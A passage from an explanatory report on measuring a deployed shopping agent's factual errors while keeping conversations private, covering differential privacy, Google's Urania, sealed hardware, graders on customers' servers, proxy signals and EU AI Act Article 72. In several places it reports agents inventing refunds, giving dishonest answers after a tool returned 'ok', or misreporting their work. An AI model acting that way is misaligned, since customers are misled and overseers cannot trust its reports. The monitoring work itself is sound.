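| 400 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 3.1 | 7.1 |

The noise shifts the rate by about 7 points in a sample of 20 conversations, which makes the result useless, but it barely matters in a sample of 4,000. It becomes smaller than the sampling error at about 100 conversations, so a company that samples enough to measure a 2% error rate properly loses little accuracy by adding noise to protect a single count.

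When a company publishes more counts, each one needs more noise to keep the same overall protection, because the values of ε for results from the same conversations add up. If the shop tracks 20 kinds of error and wants a total ε of 1, each count gets an ε of 0.05, and the noise on each rises to about 28. On 4,000 conversations, that is 0.7 percentage points, about three times the sampling error.

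Frequent customers cause a similar problem. A customer with ten conversations can change a count by up to ten, so hiding their contribution takes ten times as much noise. The shop could use only one randomly chosen conversation per customer. That solves the problem for a single report, but a customer who writes every week still appears in every weekly report, so the values of ε add up again.

### Urania and the loss of unusual topics

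Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google designed Urania to produce summaries like Clio's with a formal privacy guarantee. Urania adds noise when it groups conversations and when it measures each group's size, and it skips any group whose noisy size is too small. A model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the final summary receives only the most common keywords, not the conversations, so it can't repeat details from them.

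The team ran Urania on public chatbot conversations and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio were also found by Urania. Each ε in the table is the sum over all steps, including the choice of keywords.

| Setting | Total ε | Topics found |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
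| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

Urania's strictest setting, ε = 5, is much looser than ε = 1. At that setting, one conversation could change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 148, yet Urania still lost more than nine-tenths of the topics. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the loosest setting with noise to about 300 at the strictest.

Language models comparing individual summaries preferred Urania's to the simplified Clio's 62% to 70% of the time. The figure was 64% even at the strictest setting, because comparing two summaries doesn't show whether a whole topic is missing.

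Counting a known kind of error therefore loses much less accuracy than discovering a new one. A shop that already tracks invented refunds can publish a noisy count and lose almost no accuracy. But if its agent starts inventing courier strikes, those conversations may never form a group large enough to appear in a summary.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues tested Urania only on public data, but Google has since used it on real requests to its Nano Banana image generator, in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026). Urania's guarantee covers each conversation separately, and its designers list protecting all of a user's conversations together as an open problem.

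### Sealed hardware

Differential privacy protects a system's output, but the system still has to process the raw conversations. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin et al., 2025) describes a Google system that processes them in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that hides data even from the machine's owner. According to Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, outsiders can inspect what processing the system allows.

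Inside the protected area, a language model labels each record and the software counts the labels. Slides from a 2026 USENIX conference show that an analyst can give the model any instructions but sees only noisy counts of labels, such as a business meeting or an encounter with aliens. The system limits how much each user can add to the counts and uses an ε of 1 per user when deciding which labels to reveal. A label that applies to only one person's record should stay hidden.

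The analyst could in principle write instructions for a grader, such as to mark every response that contradicts the returns policy. The grader would also need the policy and the tool results inside the protected area, because sealed hardware does not make its verdicts more accurate.

### Running the grader on the customer's servers

A supplier can also install its grader on the customer's own computers and receive only counts. Suppose a company supplies the returns agent to 200 shops. Each month, software at each shop picks 400 responses at random and gives the grader the responses, the tool calls and the shop's policy. One shop might send back this table:

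| Task | Responses checked | With a wrong claim | With a costly wrong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 300 | 3 | 0 |
| Refunds | 100 | 5 | 2 |

The shop's error rate is 8/400, or 2%. The table should also include the version numbers of the agent and the grader, because the supplier can't work these out later.

Small counts can reveal details of individual conversations. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, so the one remaining conversation must show high frustration. If each shop adds noise at ε = 1 to its total number of wrong responses to hide such details, the noise partly cancels when the supplier adds up the 200 totals. The combined noise is about 20 on roughly 1,600 errors in 80,000 responses, or 0.025 percentage points. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a stricter design,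 in which cryptography and protected hardware let the company obtain only anonymized totals.

If a shop's manager complains that the grader marked a correct answer as wrong, the supplier can't read the answer to find out why. The agent may have given the shop's 30-day return policy, while the grader applied the legal minimum of 14 days. The shop's staff can check random samples of flagged and passed responses and report how many verdicts were wrong. The supplier can then correct the agent's error rate for the grader's mistakes, but it still can't see what caused them.

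New kinds of error are hard to identify for the same reason. If the grader has a category for "other errors" and its count rises from 5 to 40, the supplier knows something has happened but not what. The supplier can ask the shop to describe the fault, or try to reproduce it in artificial conversations.

The supplier also can't grade old conversations again. Suppose the shop's rate rises from 2% in May to 3% in June, and the supplier replaced the grader on June 1. With the May conversations, it could run the new grader on them and see whether the rate was already 3%. Without them, it has to plan ahead and run both graders on the same responses before the switch. The shop would then send back four numbers:

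| | New grader flags | New grader passes |
|---|---|---|
| Old grader flags | 70 | 10 |
| Old grader passes | 50 | 3,870 |

The old grader flags 80 of these 4,000 responses, or 2%, and the new one flags 120, or 3%, so the change of grader alone could explain the rise in June.

Retention limits restrict when the grader can run, even on the customer's servers. If the shop deletes conversations after seven days and a shopper complains about a missing refund after three weeks, the shop will no longer have the conversation in which the agent promised it. With zero retention, the grader has to finish before the text is deleted. The shop can keep a short record that leaves out the text but includes, for example, the agent's version, whether the grader found a promised refund and whether the refund tool returned a confirmation number. It can later use these records to count broken promises, but only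 the kinds it thought to record.

### Signals that need no text

Operators can also count events that an agent's software records anyway, without a grader.

| Signal | Why it may point to an error | Why it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tool calls | The agent may invent the missing result | An honest agent reports the failure |
| Retries | The agent may be stuck | The agent may be checking its work |
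| Corrections by the customer | The customer may have noticed a mistake | The customer may have changed their mind |
| Handovers to a person | The agent may have confused the customer | The agent may have rightly declined to guess |

(Software can count corrections made with a button or a form. Finding them in a conversation takes a model that reads the text, even if no person does.)

No published study appears to have measured how well these signals track factual errors in a deployed agent, and the nearest evidence is discouraging. Nadgir and colleagues found that the number of tool errors was unrelated to whether agents succeeded. In tests by Sethi and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest answers only when the tool returned "ok", so a log of failed calls would have missed those answers and recorded only harmless cases. Corrections are also a mixed signal, since fewer than a quarter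 of the developвers' corrections and objections that Tang and colleagues examined involved an agent's false account of its work.

Even a signal related to errors can be a poor measure of them. Suppose 2% of the shop's conversations contain an error, and the agent hands over 10% of those to a person but only 5% of the rest. Then 3.9% of the conversations handed over contain an error, about twice the average. But 90% of the conversations with errors are not handed over. If the error rate rose from 2% to 3%, the handover rate would rise only from 5.10% to 5.15%. Detecting that change reliably would take about 3 million conversations in each period, compared with 3,800 if a perfect grader checked them.

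A low handover rate can be a bad sign, because an agent that guesses when it should ask a person for help will have fewer handovers and more errors. A shop that rewards its agent for avoiding handovers encourages guessing, just as ranking models by accuracy does.

Business records give better evidence when they concern the same event as the agent's claim. The shop's agent might close each conversation with a status such as "refunded". If 500 conversations in a month have that status and the payment system shows refunds for only 480 of those orders, 20 customers may be waiting for refunds that were never issued. This check requires no conversation text or grader, but it works only for claims about events that another system records, so it wouldn't catch the agent misstating the law.

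### The EU's duty to monitor after sale

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyze data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to its risks. The data may come from the organizations that use the system or from other sources, and must allow the provider to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, which include accuracy. The provider must also include a monitoring plan in the system's technical documentation.

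High-risk uses include hiring, education and access to essential services. An agent that screens job applications could be covered, but the shop's refund agent probably isn't. Article 72 doesn't set a maximum error rate or require anyone to read conversations. The Act leaves EU data protection law in force, so the duty to monitor doesn't override limits on the use of personal data.

The Act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026. The amendments that the EU adopted that summer did not list Article 72 among the parts they postponed, so Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the monitoring duty as in force since August 2 for AI in certain regulated products. But the amendments did postpone the rules that define high-risk systems and set the requirements a provider must monitor. Those rules apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as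 hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

For most providers, Article 72 will therefore have little practical effect before December 2027. Systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect will generally be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2, 2030. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives September 2, 2027 as the European Commission's deadline for publishing guidance on the monitoring plan. That guidance must include a template and could settle whether counts from a customer's servers are enough when the provider can't see the underlying conversations.
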